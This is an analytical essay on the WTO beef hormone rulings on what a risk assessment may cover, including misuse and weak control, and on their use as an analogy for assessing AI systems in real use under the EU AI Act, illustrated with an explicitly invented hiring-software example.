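# The WTO beef hormone ruling on "real-world" risk and its use in arguments about AI risk assessment

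## The beef hormone dispute and the ruling on real-world risk

In 1996 the United States and Canada challenged a ban by the European Communities, the forerunner of the European Union, on meat from cattle treated with growth hormones, arguing that no science supported it. They brought the dispute, known as *EC–Hormones*, to the World Trade Organization (WTO), where a three-member panel ruled against the ban in August 1997. In January 1998 the Appellate Body, the WTO's standing body for appeals on points of law, agreed that the ban was unlawful but corrected the panel on what a risk assessment is. In paragraph 187 of its report, *EC Measures Concerning Meat and Meat Products (Hormones)* (1998), the Appellate Body wrote that a risk assessment covers risk "in the real world where people live and work and die".

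AI risk assessment raises a similar question about whether to judge a system's risks by testing it under controlled conditions or by studying it in the settings where people use it. How much the ruling helps answer that question depends on what the Appellate Body decided, which in turn depends on details about cattle, veterinary drugs and treaty wording.

### The hormones and the ban

Oestradiol-17β, progesterone and testosterone occur naturally in humans and animals. Trenbolone acetate, zeranol and melengestrol acetate (MGA) are synthetic compounds that mimic them. All six make cattle gain weight faster, and the United States had approved them for that purpose. According to the WTO panel's report on the American complaint, *EC Measures Concerning Meat and Meat Products (Hormones)* (1997), American farmers implanted five of the hormones as pellets in the animal's ear, which the slaughterhouse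 throws away, and mixed MGA into the feed.

European worry about hormones in meat grew through the 1970s. Farmers in France had illegally given the synthetic oestrogen DES to veal calves, and people in Italy suspected that veal was causing hormonal irregularities in adolescents. Consumer organisations called for a boycott, and the veal market suffered badly. In July 1981 the Council of Ministers prohibited hormones in livestock farming, but it let member states keep permitting five of the six for growth promotion while scientists studied them. An expert group under Professor G.E. Lamming reported in 1982 that the three natural hormones would not harm consumers "when used under the appropriate conditions", and asked for more data on the synthetic hormones trenbolone and zeranol. The European Commission proposed allowing controlled use of the natural hormones. The European Parliament and the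 Council rejected this, and the Commission disbanded the Lamming group just before it was to deliver its final report on the two synthetic ones. In March 1988 a directive banned all use of the hormones for growth promotion. It applied to European farmers as well as importers, though veterinarians could still use the natural hormones for treatment and breeding.

International food-safety bodies took a different view. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets food standards under two United Nations agencies, voted in 1995 to adopt standards for five of the hormones (all but MGA). It relied on an independent expert committee, known as JECFA, that had found the residues unlikely to be a hazard when farmers followed good veterinary practice. Good veterinary practice means giving a drug in the officially authorised way, including the dose and the withdrawal period, which is the time that must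 pass before slaughter. Residues could be far below the safe level. For zeranol, JECFA set that level at 70 micrograms per kilogram of edible tissue, for a person eating half a kilogram of meat every day for life. Under good practice, the average residue in muscle did not exceed 0.2 micrograms per kilogram.

The United States tried and failed to settle the dispute under older trade rules in 1987, and in 1989 it imposed duties of 100 per cent on a list of European products. When the WTO was created in 1995, a new treaty, the SPS Agreement, took effect. It covers sanitary and phytosanitary measures, which are the rules states use to protect human, animal and plant life or health from risks such as unsafe food, pests and diseases. The United States requested consultations under the agreement in January 1996, and Canada brought a parallel complaint. The same three panellists heard both cases,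 questioned scientific experts in February 1997 and issued two nearly identical reports that August. They found that the ban breached the agreement in three ways: it was not based on a risk assessment, it departed from international standards without justification, and it reflected arbitrary differences in protection that amounted to discrimination or a disguised trade barrier.

The Appellate Body upheld only the finding about risk assessment. It saw evidence in the record of real public anxiety about cancer and of scandals over the smuggling and black-market sale of banned veterinary drugs, but not of a protectionist plot.

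### What the treaty requires

Article 2.2 of the SPS Agreement sets out the basic obligation. A member may apply a health measure only as far as necessary, must base it on scientific principles, and may not keep it "without sufficient scientific evidence". An exception allows provisional measures when the evidence is insufficient, but the Communities expressly declined to rely on it.

Article 5.1 makes that general duty more specific by requiring members to base their measures on "an assessment, as appropriate to the circumstances, of the risks" to life or health. The assessment must take into account the techniques that international organisations have developed. The WTO Appellate Body held that Articles 2.2 and 5.1 should constantly be read together, so Article 2.2's requirement of scientific principles and sufficient evidence affects what counts as an assessment.

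Annex A, paragraph 4, defines a risk assessment for food as "the evaluation of the potential for adverse effects on human or animal health" from additives, contaminants, toxins or disease-causing organisms. Hormone residues in beef counted as contaminants.

Article 5.2 requires members to take into account available scientific evidence; relevant production processes; relevant methods of inspection, sampling and testing; and matters such as the prevalence of pests and diseases, ecological conditions and quarantine. Most of the argument in *EC–Hormones* about the scope of risk assessment concerned how broadly to read the second and third items.

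### Where the panel drew the line

The WTO panel divided a government's decision into two stages. It described the first, risk assessment, as a scientific examination of data and factual studies, not "a policy exercise involving social value judgments made by political bodies". Those judgments belonged to the second stage, risk management, in which a government decides how much of the assessed risk to accept and what to do about it.

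The panel's position reflects a sensible worry that the duty to have a risk assessment would constrain a government very little if it could count its citizens' unease as part of the assessment. The layout of Article 5 also gave the panel some support, since the opening paragraphs deal with assessing risks and the later ones with choosing a level of protection. The panel recorded that both sides accepted a description of risk assessment as a scientific process.

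But the line between risk assessment and risk management affected which evidence counted. In 1989 a committee of the European Parliament reported on illegal hormone use in several member states. The Pimenta Report argued that the scientists' reassurances assumed strict conditions of use that farms could not meet in practice, and it warned of inexperienced application, wrong doses and unsupervised injections. The panel classed the Parliament's reports as non-scientific and put them under risk management. It thus excluded a claim about how people handled the drugs from the risk assessment because of the kind of body that had made it.

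### How the Appellate Body rewrote the test

The WTO Appellate Body began by finding that the panel's distinction between risk assessment and risk management had "no textual basis" (paragraph 181). Article 5 and Annex A of the SPS Agreement refer to risk assessment, but the term "risk management" appears nowhere in the agreement. The Appellate Body said that an interpreter must read the words the parties used, not words "which the interpreter may feel should have been used".

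On this point, the Appellate Body ruled only that the label "risk management" cannot be used to narrow what a risk assessment may examine. It did not deny that assessing a danger differs from deciding what to do about it. Elsewhere in the same report, it called a member's choice of its own level of protection an autonomous right, and making that choice is different from assessing a danger.

The panel had set out a two-step test, which was to identify any adverse effects and then evaluate the "potential or probability" that they would occur. The Appellate Body accepted the two steps but objected to treating "potential" and "probability" as equivalents (paragraph 184). Citing dictionary definitions, it said that "potential" relates to what is possible, while "probability" refers to degrees of likelihood and so implies a higher threshold. In its view, the panel's use of "probability" had added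 a quantitative element to a definition that lacked one.

The difference had arisen over an estimate by Dr Lucier, one of the scientists advising the panel. He said that about 110,000 of every million women alive in the United States, Canada and Europe would get breast cancer, and estimated that one of those cases would come from eating meat containing oestrogens used as prescribed to promote growth. The panel responded in a footnote that the estimate represented a statistical range of zero to one in a million, "not a scientifically identified risk". To the Communities, this looked like a demand that governments quantify a danger before acting on it.

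The Appellate Body found the panel's phrase "scientifically identified" ambiguous (paragraph 186). It accepted the phrase if it meant only that someone must be able to ascertain the risk, since a government could not otherwise know or show that the risk existed. It also agreed that Article 5.1 does not concern the uncertainty that remains about every substance because science can never prove complete safety. But if the panel meant that an assessment must show a risk of some minimum size, the Appellate Body found no basis for that requirement in the treaty. A small risk can therefore support a measure, provided it is more than merely theoretical.

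Paragraph 187 addresses the kinds of evidence and the kinds of cause that a risk assessment may cover. The Appellate Body observed that scientific evidence comes first in the Article 5.2 list but is "only the beginning" of it. The panel had described risk assessment as a "scientific process". The Appellate Body accepted that description if it meant "a process characterized by systematic, disciplined and objective enquiry and analysis", but rejected it if it meant excluding everything that the laboratory methods of the physical sciences cannot quantify.

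The reason is that the list includes production processes and inspection methods, which biochemistry or pharmacology cannot wholly investigate. How often inspectors test carcasses, and what they miss, depends on how an organisation works. The Appellate Body added that nothing indicates that the drafters meant the list to be closed. It concluded that the risk to evaluate is not only what scientists can establish in a tightly controlled laboratory but also "risk in human societies as they actually exist", which it restated as the "actual potential" for harm to health in the real world.

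Two features of that sentence are easy to miss when it is quoted alone. Its "not only … but also" wording keeps laboratory findings in the assessment and adds the wider inquiry to them. It also comes a few lines after the Appellate Body's approval of systematic and objective enquiry. The Appellate Body widened the subject matter of risk assessment without relaxing the discipline it expects. Under this reading, a study of how farmers misuse a drug can qualify, but the paragraph gives no basis for counting public fear of the drug without any inquiry behind it.

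### Abuse, weak control and the condition of good practice

The passage mattered in the case because the Communities relied on two sorts of risk. The first was the biochemical risk from hormone residues to people who eat meat from correctly treated cattle. The second arose when farmers did not follow good veterinary practice and inspectors failed to catch them. Detection was particularly difficult for the natural hormones, because residue from an implant is practically indistinguishable from what the animal makes itself.

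The WTO panel accepted that a risk assessment might consider inspection difficulties specific to one substance in one food, but it excluded the general problem of getting people to obey the rules. It reasoned that such problems can exist for any substance and stem from things like "economic incentives for abuse", which it called non-scientific factors and assigned to risk management.

The panel added that, even if it was wrong on this point, the Communities had not shown that these hormones were harder to control than other veterinary drugs they allowed, or that control would be harder if the hormones' use were regulated than if it were banned. Some of the panel's experts thought abuse would probably be more frequent under a ban. The United States argued that no system of laws achieves perfect compliance, and that a general concern about non-compliance cannot justify a prohibition.

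The WTO Appellate Body sided with the Communities on the legal point. It relied on Article 5.2 of the treaty, which lists production processes and inspection, sampling and testing, and on Article 8 and Annex C, which deal with control and inspection procedures. It found this language "amply sufficient" to let an assessor consider both failures to follow good veterinary practice and difficulties in enforcing it (paragraph 205).

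The Appellate Body then noted that most, if not all, of the reassuring studies had found the five hormones safe for growth promotion if farmers followed good veterinary practice. The logical inference was that without good practice, this use "may or may not be 'safe'" (paragraph 206). The United States and Canada both accepted this inference at the oral hearing, and the United States remarked that the studies did not address whether the hormones were unsafe when misused. Since the purpose of the treaty is to protect health, the Appellate Body saw good reason to allow examination of all such risks, "whatever their precise and immediate origin may be".

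The inference is weak evidence of danger, though. A study that assumes correct use does not test incorrect use, so it cannot show that incorrect use is harmful. Several of the panel's experts thought that the five hormones would in many cases remain safe even without good practice, and the zeranol figures suggest why. The Appellate Body identified a gap in the evidence that an assessor was entitled to investigate.

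The Appellate Body did not require assessors to evaluate risks from abuse and poor control "in each and every case". They may examine such risks when they arise, and whether doing so is necessary or proper depends on the case. The "fundamental legal error" was to exclude these risks in advance. This is slightly in tension with Article 5.2, under which members "shall" take the listed factors into account. The word "relevant" probably reconciles the two, because members must consider inspection methods only where they are relevant, and in many disputes nobody will have reason to think that misuse matters.

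### In what sense the passage is a dictum

In common-law countries such as England and the United States, lawyers call a judge's opinion on a point of law a dictum if it is "not necessary to the determination of the case before the court", in the traditional definition that Gao quotes in *Dictum on Dicta* (2018). It is an *obiter dictum* if nobody argued the point and the judges did not fully consider it. If the parties argued the point and the court considered it carefully, the opinion is traditionally called a "judicial dictum", which carries more persuasive weight but still does not bind later courts.

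The reading of risk assessment in paragraph 187 is a dictum in the sense that the outcome did not depend on it. The ban failed under both the panel's narrow reading and the wider one. The panel had already found, in its fallback reasoning, that the Communities had supplied no assessment of the harm that misuse might cause. The WTO Appellate Body could have endorsed that finding without deciding the scope of Article 5.2.

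But the statement was deliberate. The Communities had appealed specifically against the panel's exclusion of control problems, the United States had answered, and the Appellate Body treated the exclusion as an error of law that needed correcting. Paragraph 253(j) of its formal conclusions modifies the panel's interpretation by "holding" that the treaty requires no minimum quantifiable risk and does not exclude in advance factors that laboratory methods cannot quantify. If common-law terms apply at all, "judicial dictum" is the closest fit for that core of the statement.

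Other parts of paragraph 187 carry less authority. The formal conclusions omit the phrase about the real world. The ruling also did not depend on the statement that the Article 5.2 list is open, because the Appellate Body found that the listed factors already covered abuse and control risks. According to the WTO panel, no party had argued before it that unlisted factors, such as consumer preferences, could enter a risk assessment. Paragraph 187 is therefore stronger authority for rejecting a laboratory-only test than for treating the list as open.

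The classification may also matter little in the WTO. Gao wrote his article after the United States blocked the reappointment of an Appellate Body member in 2016, partly over alleged *obiter dicta*, and he argues that the concept has no proper place there. Common-law courts need it because their holdings bind later courts, whereas an Appellate Body report formally binds only the parties to the dispute. WTO members collectively adopt the reports. According to the WTO's *Dispute Settlement Reports 1998*, they adopted the panel's report in the American case, as modified on appeal, on 13 February 1998.

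In practice, the Appellate Body's reasoning influences later disputes more than the formal rule suggests. In a 2008 dispute over American duties on Mexican steel, it said that adjudicators should resolve the same legal question in the same way "absent cogent reasons". A later panel deciding what a risk assessment may cover would therefore have had to take paragraph 187 into account.

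## Why the European ban still failed, and how later trade rulings treated the passage

The Communities won the argument about what a risk assessment may cover, but they still needed one that supported the ban. Article 5.1 requires a health measure to be "based on" a risk assessment, and the outcome depended on the meaning of that phrase.

The panel had required a government to show that its officials actually took a risk assessment into account when they adopted or kept the measure, and it noted that the preambles of the European directives mentioned no scientific studies. The WTO Appellate Body rejected this procedural requirement. It looked instead for an objective relationship between the measure and a risk assessment, which could come from another country or an international organisation.

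The Appellate Body said the results of the assessment must "sufficiently warrant" the measure, meaning that they must reasonably support it, and called this link a "rational relationship" (paragraph 193). The assessment need not reach a single conclusion and can set out dissenting views beside the mainstream one. A responsible government may act in good faith on a divergent opinion "coming from qualified and respected sources" (paragraph 194), especially when the danger is life-threatening and seems imminent. The test is fairly generous, but the evidence the Communities submitted did not meet it.

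### Evidence about hormones, but not about meat

The panel accepted that some of the European material, in particular the Lamming Report and JECFA's 1988 and 1989 reports, met the minimum requirements of a risk assessment. But these documents concluded that the hormones were safe for growth promotion. The Communities therefore relied on 1987 monographs from the International Agency for Research on Cancer, and on articles and opinions by individual scientists, seven of whom sat in the European delegation.

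This material showed that the hormones could cause cancer, but it did not examine residues in meat from cattle treated to promote growth. This matters because a substance that causes cancer at one dose may have no detectable effect in the trace amounts left in a steak, and the treaty defines the risk as one arising from the substance's presence in food. The WTO Appellate Body called the studies relevant but not "sufficiently specific to the case at hand" (paragraph 200). The panel's experts also said that JECFA had already considered the agency's data when it reached its reassuring conclusions.

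The requirement that evidence address the specific risk at issue, and not only a general hazard, was especially hard on the Communities in the case of MGA. They argued that MGA imitates progesterone, so research on progesterone and similar compounds applied to it. But they had no study showing how closely the substances were related, or what MGA residues in meat do to people. The United States and Canada had their own assessments but declined to submit them, saying the material was proprietary. The Appellate Body still upheld the finding that there was no risk assessment for MGA, which left the Communities in breach.

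### Dr Lucier's one woman in a million

The closest thing to a figure for the danger from treated meat was Dr Lucier's estimate that it would cause one case of breast cancer per million women. He thought that oestrogens from all outside sources, including eggs, plants and fungi, might account for several thousand of the 110,000 cases expected among those women.

In a footnote, the WTO Appellate Body applied the figure for meat to the European Union's 1995 population of 371 million and calculated that, if the estimate was realistic, up to 371 people could get cancer in this way. The calculation is wrong because it applies a rate for women to the whole population. If women made up slightly more than half of the population, the figure falls to about 190 cases over the women's lifetimes, not per year.

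A government might reasonably want to prevent 190 cancers. The Appellate Body objected to the source of the estimate, not its size, because it had just held that the treaty sets no minimum size of risk. Dr Lucier did not claim to have derived the number from studies, by him or under his supervision, of hormone residues in meat from treated cattle. Other studies did address such residues, and the Appellate Body found that his "single divergent opinion" was not enough to overturn them (paragraph 198).

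This can be reconciled with the permission, four paragraphs earlier, to follow a respectable minority, because that passage describes scientists "who have investigated the particular issue at hand". Dr Lucier was qualified but had not investigated that issue. His estimate also assumed correct use of the hormones, so it could not support the Communities' other argument, about abuse.

### A risk that Europe named but did not assess

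The law allowed the European Communities to consider risks from the abuse of hormones, but the WTO Appellate Body also asked whether they had submitted an assessment of the existence and level of those risks (paragraph 207). Such an assessment would have covered misuse and weak control within the United States and Canada and at Europe's own borders. The Communities had only pointed out that the studies that found the hormones safe assumed good veterinary practice, and had not evaluated what would happen without it.

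Someone might have examined the problem scientifically on two occasions. The European Parliament's committee of inquiry had heard evidence before the Pimenta Report of 1989, but the Communities gave the panel none of the original studies. In 1995 a European scientific conference held a workshop on detection and control, but only one paper there, on sampling strategies, discussed the problem systematically. The paper offered a theoretical framework and did not investigate what was happening in the exporting countries or at the border. The Appellate Body thought it might "at best" be the beginning of an assessment.

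The record did not reasonably support a ban, because it contained no assessment of misuse and the studies of correct use mostly found the hormones safe (paragraph 208). There is some force to the objection that illegal use is hard to document and that an importing country has limited means of watching farmers abroad, but the Communities did gather evidence on misuse within a few years.

### Japan's apples and the burden of proof

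Before that evidence reached the Appellate Body, Japan tried a similar argument about human error. It restricted imports of American apples to keep out fire blight, a bacterial disease of fruit trees. Its rules included three orchard inspections a year and a 500-metre buffer zone. The United States argued that mature apples without symptoms do not spread the disease. Japan answered that export controls can fail and let through other apples that might be infected.

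In *Japan–Apples* (2003), the WTO Appellate Body agreed that an importing country may consider handling errors and illegal actions, because one of the panel's experts had said that plant inspections are rarely fully effective. But Japan had to prove the facts it asserted. Its only evidence about American controls was an incident in November 2002, when apples shipped from Washington State to Taiwan contained moth larvae. Nothing in the record suggested that the wrong apples had ever reached Japan, and the experts called the risk "small" or "debatable".

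Japan's risk assessment was also not specific enough. It grouped together all the plants that might carry fire blight, although the danger varies a great deal from one to another. The WTO Appellate Body explained that an assessor has to connect a possible harm to its cause, as in the risk of cancer from smoking rather than a "risk of cancer" in general. Japan could organise its assessment by disease or by product, but it had to give a likelihood for apples in particular. For pests and plant diseases, the treaty requires an assessment of "likelihood", which is more demanding than the "potential" for harm that it requires for food. Japan had also assessed only the restrictions already in force, although the treaty required it to consider others that might be applied.

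Japan wanted the panel to judge the science in light of its own cautious approach. The Appellate Body refused, saying that a panel need not favour the importing country's view over that of the experts it consults. Neven and Weiler (2006), in *Japan – Measures Affecting the Importation of Apples*, emphasise that the SPS Agreement constrains measures against risk even where there is no discrimination or protectionism.

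### The biotech bans

In *EC–Biotech* (2006) the United States, Canada and Argentina challenged Europe's handling of genetically modified crops. Part of the case concerned nine bans that six member states had imposed on products already approved at European level. European scientific committees had assessed these products favourably and kept that view after reviewing the six states' evidence.

The panel found that the bans were not based on a risk assessment. Documents in which a government raised possible harms without evaluating them did not count as one, and the committees' own assessments did not support the bans. The states also could not rely on the exception for provisional measures, because the committees had found enough evidence to assess the risks. The panel did accept that where an assessment itself records uncertainty, a government may take this into account in choosing its measure.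 The decision did not depend on misuse, and nobody appealed it.

### The second hormones case

After the 1998 ruling, the Communities commissioned 17 studies, and a scientific committee advising the European Commission issued opinions in 1999, 2000 and 2002. In 2003 a new directive made the ban on oestradiol-17β permanent and the bans on the other five hormones provisional. The United States and Canada were not satisfied and kept up their trade retaliation, so the Communities brought a complaint against them. The WTO Appellate Body ruled on it in 2008 in *United States – Continued Suspension of Obligations in the EC – Hormones Dispute*, usually cited together with the parallel Canadian case as *US/Canada–Continued Suspension*.

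In its 1999 opinion, the committee discussed three kinds of misuse: misplaced implants, use in animals for which the product was not approved, and black-market drugs. For its 2002 opinion, the committee had a study that simulated disregard of good veterinary practice, and it concluded that oestradiol levels in meat from treated cattle could be two to several hundred times those in meat from untreated cattle. European inspectors also visited the United States and Canada in 2000 to look at their controls.

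The panel's experts disagreed about how much misuse of the hormones mattered. Dr Guttenplan thought that adverse effects were unlikely under good practice, but that the potential for adverse effects "may be significant" without it. Dr Boobis accepted that misuse created a hazard but thought the likely risks were very low. The panel hardly engaged with their views. It reasoned that misuse affects only how much hormone ends up in the meat, and that the Communities had not specifically evaluated whether residues in meat cause harm in the first place.

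The WTO Appellate Body quoted paragraph 187 and held that the panel should have considered the evidence on misuse before concluding that the assessment lacked specificity, because the amount of hormone people eat affects whether it can harm them. It accused the panel of trying to "rewrite" the 1998 report by bringing back the rigid distinction between risk assessment and risk management. When the United States and Canada argued that farmers had no economic incentive to overdose their cattle, the Appellate Body replied that the panel could have looked into this but had not.

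The Appellate Body kept the specificity requirement but made it easier for assessors to meet. The Communities had to show that harm could arise from residues in meat from treated cattle. They did not have to prove direct causation or separate the effect of those residues from that of every other source of oestrogen. It was enough that the extra exposure was one factor contributing to the possible harm. The Appellate Body also said that demanding tests on people would be unethical.

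It also spelled out how a panel should review a government's assessment:

- Identify the scientific basis of the measure, which may be a minority view.
- Check that this basis comes from a qualified and respected source and has the rigour of legitimate science.
- Ask whether the assessor's reasoning is objective and coherent, and whether the evidence supports the conclusions.
- Decide whether the results sufficiently warrant the measure.

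The panel had instead surveyed its experts and chosen the science it considered best. Two of those experts, Dr Boisseau and Dr Boobis, had helped produce JECFA's evaluations of the same hormones, and the panel had asked them to judge a European assessment that criticised JECFA's work. The Appellate Body found this unfair to the European Communities.

The Appellate Body reversed the panel's finding against the oestradiol ban but did not uphold the ban. The panel's reasoning had too many flaws and the facts were too contested for the Appellate Body to complete the analysis, so it made no finding on whether the ban complied with Article 5.1. The ruling is therefore good authority that a panel must take evidence of misuse seriously, but it does not establish that the European evidence was sufficient. Even Dr Guttenplan, whose testimony helped the Communities most, called the evidence on the occurrence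 of adverse effects "weak".

One contemporary comment, *Administrative Law Tools and the Mood of the Appellate Body Decision* (2008), compared the ruling to a 1951 US Supreme Court case on how far courts should defer to an agency's findings of fact. Justice Frankfurter wrote in that case that judges must respect a "mood", which serves as a standard for judgment rather than a set of rigid rules. The comparison seems apt, because words like "coherent" and "respected" leave much to the attitude of whoever applies them.

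### How much room governments should have

In 2008, Australia had supported the Communities, telling the Appellate Body that panels owe "considerable deference" to a government's risk assessment, while New Zealand had defended the panel. Two years later the two countries were opponents in *Australia–Apples*, a dispute over Australia's restrictions on New Zealand apples because of fire blight and the apple leafcurling midge. The WTO Appellate Body's *Australia – Measures Affecting the Importation of Apples from New Zealand* (2010) records that Australia complained on appeal about the panel's treatment of expert testimony, among other things.

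Australia's analysts had relied on expert judgement at many steps in their assessment. Australia argued that the panel should have asked only whether those judgements fell within a range that scientists would consider legitimate. The Appellate Body disagreed. It held that a panel should not demand that the underlying science be mainstream, but may examine the assessor's reasoning and check whether the evidence supports each important conclusion. The ruling added little on misuse, but it is important because it showed that a government could still lose under the 2008 standard of review.

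Scholars have criticised these rulings from opposite sides. Reinhard Quick and Andreas Blüthner, in *Has the Appellate Body Erred?* (1999), attacked the 1998 ruling for weakening the treaty's constraints on governments. If minority opinions, misuse and poor enforcement all count, a government determined to keep a product out can usually find something to cite. The best reply is that the Communities could rely on all three in 1998 and still lost for lack of evidence.

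David Winickoff, Sheila Jasanoff and colleagues took the other side in *Adjudicating the GM Food Wars* (2005), written while the biotech case was pending. They argued that risk assessors cannot avoid value-laden choices, such as which harms to look for and what conditions of use to assume, so a trade panel that picks the better science is also picking between those choices. Where knowledge is uncertain and experts disagree, they wanted the WTO to leave more of the decision to governments. The rulings on Japan's apples and the biotech bans gave governments less discretion than they wanted. The 2008 ruling moved some way towards their position, but *Australia–Apples* then allowed panels to examine an assessor's reasoning closely.

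Alan Sykes suggested in 2002 that no stable compromise exists when the science is seriously uncertain. He argued that the evidence requirement either limits the risks a government can refuse or constrains it very little. That may be too pessimistic about the cases on misuse. The Communities failed in 1998 because they had hardly investigated the risk, and a tribunal can recognize this without deciding which scientists are right.

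The Appellate Body cannot develop the point further for now because the United States has blocked new appointments, leaving it without members since November 2020. Parties still cite its work elsewhere. The European Union filed the 2008 hormones report as a legal authority when it used the post-Brexit trade agreement to challenge Britain's ban on fishing for sandeel. The Union was now attacking a protective measure instead of defending one, and the Permanent Court of Arbitration (2025) reported that the tribunal unanimously dismissed its claim that the ban was not based on the best available scientific advice.

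## The case for assessing AI risk where systems are used

Legal writing about AI also cites the hormones ruling, but a different paragraph from the one about the real world. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that international law obliges states to reduce the risk that AI causes human extinction. Scientists disagree about whether that threat exists, so the argument relies on the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to delay measures against serious or irreversible damage.

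The precautionary principle began in environmental law, but Druzin and colleagues' argument requires it to apply more widely. In a footnote, they cite *EC–Hormones* as authority against them, because the Appellate Body wrote in paragraph 123 that outside environmental law the principle "still awaits authoritative formulation". They also acknowledge that the later biotech panel knew of no authoritative international decision recognising it as a general principle. They respond that states have since written precaution into treaties on chemicals and biotechnology, and that European courts apply it to public health.

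Precaution concerns whether a government may act before the evidence is complete, while paragraph 187 concerns which evidence bears on a risk. A government could accept a broad view of the evidence and still reject precaution. The Appellate Body came close to doing that when it held that the precautionary principle does not override the duty to have a risk assessment, and then read "risk assessment" broadly. The citation in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* therefore does not support using paragraph 187 to guide the assessment of AI, which is an analogy and needs its own argument.

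### How the analogy works

The analogy supports contextual assessment, which means judging an AI system's risk in the setting where people use it, including how they misuse it and how well anyone supervises it. The alternative is model evaluation, which means testing a model's abilities and behaviour under controlled conditions, usually before release. In its strongest form, the argument has five steps:

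1. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, shows how a system behaves under conditions the tester controls.
2. The provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, declares it fit for use on certain conditions, such as a particular purpose, trained users and human review of the results.
3. Some customers will ignore those conditions, and some of the people who should catch errors will miss them.
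4. Tests that assume the conditions hold do not reveal what happens when they fail.
5. A regulator or buyer wants to know what harm the system will do in use, and so needs evidence about the failures as well.

The benchmark corresponds to the laboratory in paragraph 187, and the provider's conditions of use correspond to good veterinary practice. Customers who ignore the conditions are like farmers who overdose their cattle, and inattentive reviewers are like inspectors who miss the residues. The fourth step is the inference in paragraph 206 that showing a product is safe if used as instructed does not show that it is safe in actual use, which applies to software as well as hormones.

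Testers can narrow that gap by simulating misuse, as the European study behind the 2002 opinion on hormones did. A simulation can show how bad the consequences of misuse are, but someone has to inspect farms to find out how often farmers misuse the hormones.

The case for assessing risk under real conditions of use is in one respect stronger for AI than for hormones. Public authorities set the conditions of good veterinary practice, whereas AI providers largely write their own conditions of use. A company that finds its product unreliable without careful supervision can require that supervision in the instructions, and its test results will then look fine. An assessor who assumes that users follow the instructions lets the company decide which risks are assessed.

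The analogy is weaker on the fifth step. The Appellate Body allowed assessors to examine abuse and poor control but did not require it every time. The ruling is a good answer to the claim that misuse is irrelevant to an AI system's risk, but it does not show that every assessment must study misuse.

### A hiring system, worked through

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applications. The company instructs employers to have a recruiter read every application the software puts in the bottom group before rejecting anyone. In the company's tests, the software wrongly puts 10 per cent of qualified applicants in that group, and recruiters correct 80 per cent of these errors. That leaves 2 per cent of qualified applicants wrongly rejected.

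An employer then buys the software to save time, and its recruiters read only a quarter of the applications in the bottom group. They are as good as the recruiters in the test, but they rescue only 20 per cent of the misplaced applicants (80 per cent of a quarter). The rate of wrongful rejection rises from 2 to 8 per cent, although the software has not changed.

The effect on particular groups can be worse. If the software misplaces 30 per cent of qualified applicants who have gaps in their careers, full review reduces their wrongful rejections to 6 per cent, while partial review leaves them at 24. The gap between these applicants and the others is 4 percentage points under full review and 16 under partial review. Testing the software alone would have revealed the 10 and 30 per cent error rates, which is valuable, but not which outcome to expect.

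These figures are invented, which is the argument's weak point. Someone who objects to the software because recruiters might skip the review is in the position of the European Communities in 1998, which named a risk but did not assess it. The specificity requirement would call for evidence about how recruiters use this kind of software at this kind of employer. Grozdanovski and De Cooman (2023), in *Forget the Facts, Aim for the Rights!*, make a similar point about the technology itself when they argue that a gender bias in one CV scanner is not enough to show that all such systems will develop one. Examining real use can also make a system seem less dangerous, since an employer's recruiters might know the job better than the testers did and rescue more applicants.

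Applicants are unlikely to supply the missing evidence. Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2022) explain in *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* that people often cannot tell that an automated decision has wronged them, because they do not know the criteria and cannot easily compare their treatment with anyone else's. They also point out that a system applies the same rules to everyone it processes, so a small bias can affect many people. They consider this a main reason to regulate in advance instead of waiting for complaints. Regulating in advance creates a problem for contextual assessment, because the best evidence about use appears only after people start using the system.

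An AI provider is often better placed to gather that evidence than the Communities were. European inspectors could not watch every American farm, but a company that runs its software on its own servers can usually record whether a recruiter opened an application before rejecting it. Where such records exist, neither the provider nor its critics have a good excuse for claiming that they cannot know how customers behave.

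### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 already follows much of this approach. Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, describes it as sorting uses of AI into four tiers, from prohibited to largely unregulated. The Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use, so the same language model might face strict duties when it ranks job applicants and almost none when it suggests recipes.

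Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to run a risk management process throughout the system's life. Despite its name, the process includes what the SPS Agreement would call risk assessment. The provider must:

- identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when customers use the system for its intended purpose;
- estimate and evaluate the risks that may emerge both in that use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse;
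- evaluate other risks that come to light in data collected after the system goes on the market;
- adopt measures to deal with the risks it has identified.

Reasonably foreseeable misuse means use outside the intended purpose that can result from ordinary human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. The 1985 European directive on defective products made a similar distinction. As Grozdanovski and De Cooman note, it judged safety by what the public may expect, leaving aside any misuse that was "not reasonable under the circumstances". A recruiter who skims applications on a busy afternoon is misusing the system in a foreseeable way. Article 14 of the Act also addresses this case directly by requiring providers to design systems so that human overseers can stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on the output.

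The Act also limits how far a provider can exclude risks by how it defines the system's intended purpose, because that purpose depends on advertising and sales material as well as the instructions. If the company promises employers that they can cut their reading time by three quarters, it will struggle to argue that it intended them to read everything.

But Article 9 is narrower than paragraph 205 of the hormones ruling, because it covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or adequate technical information. The provider may be unable to use any of these to reduce the risk from an employer's decision to cut its recruiting staff. Other articles require the employer to follow the system's instructions, monitor how it works and assign competent people to supervise it. Public bodies and some private companies must also assess the effect on fundamental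 rights before they first use certain high-risk systems, but ordinary private employers do not have to.

Article 60 lets providers test listed high-risk systems, including recruitment software, in real-world conditions before release. The Act defines this as temporary testing "outside a laboratory or otherwise simulated environment", which closely resembles the wording of paragraph 187. The provider needs an approved testing plan, and the test can last up to six months, extendable once by another six. Participants must normally give informed consent and can withdraw at any time. Qualified people must oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

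These safeguards are sensible, but they make the test unlike careless everyday use. A recruiter who knows that a regulator has approved the trial and a qualified supervisor is watching will probably read the applications. The definition also confines such tests to the system's intended purpose. Tests under Article 60 can show how the software performs with real applicants and vacancies, but evidence on neglect and misuse will have to come mostly from monitoring after release.

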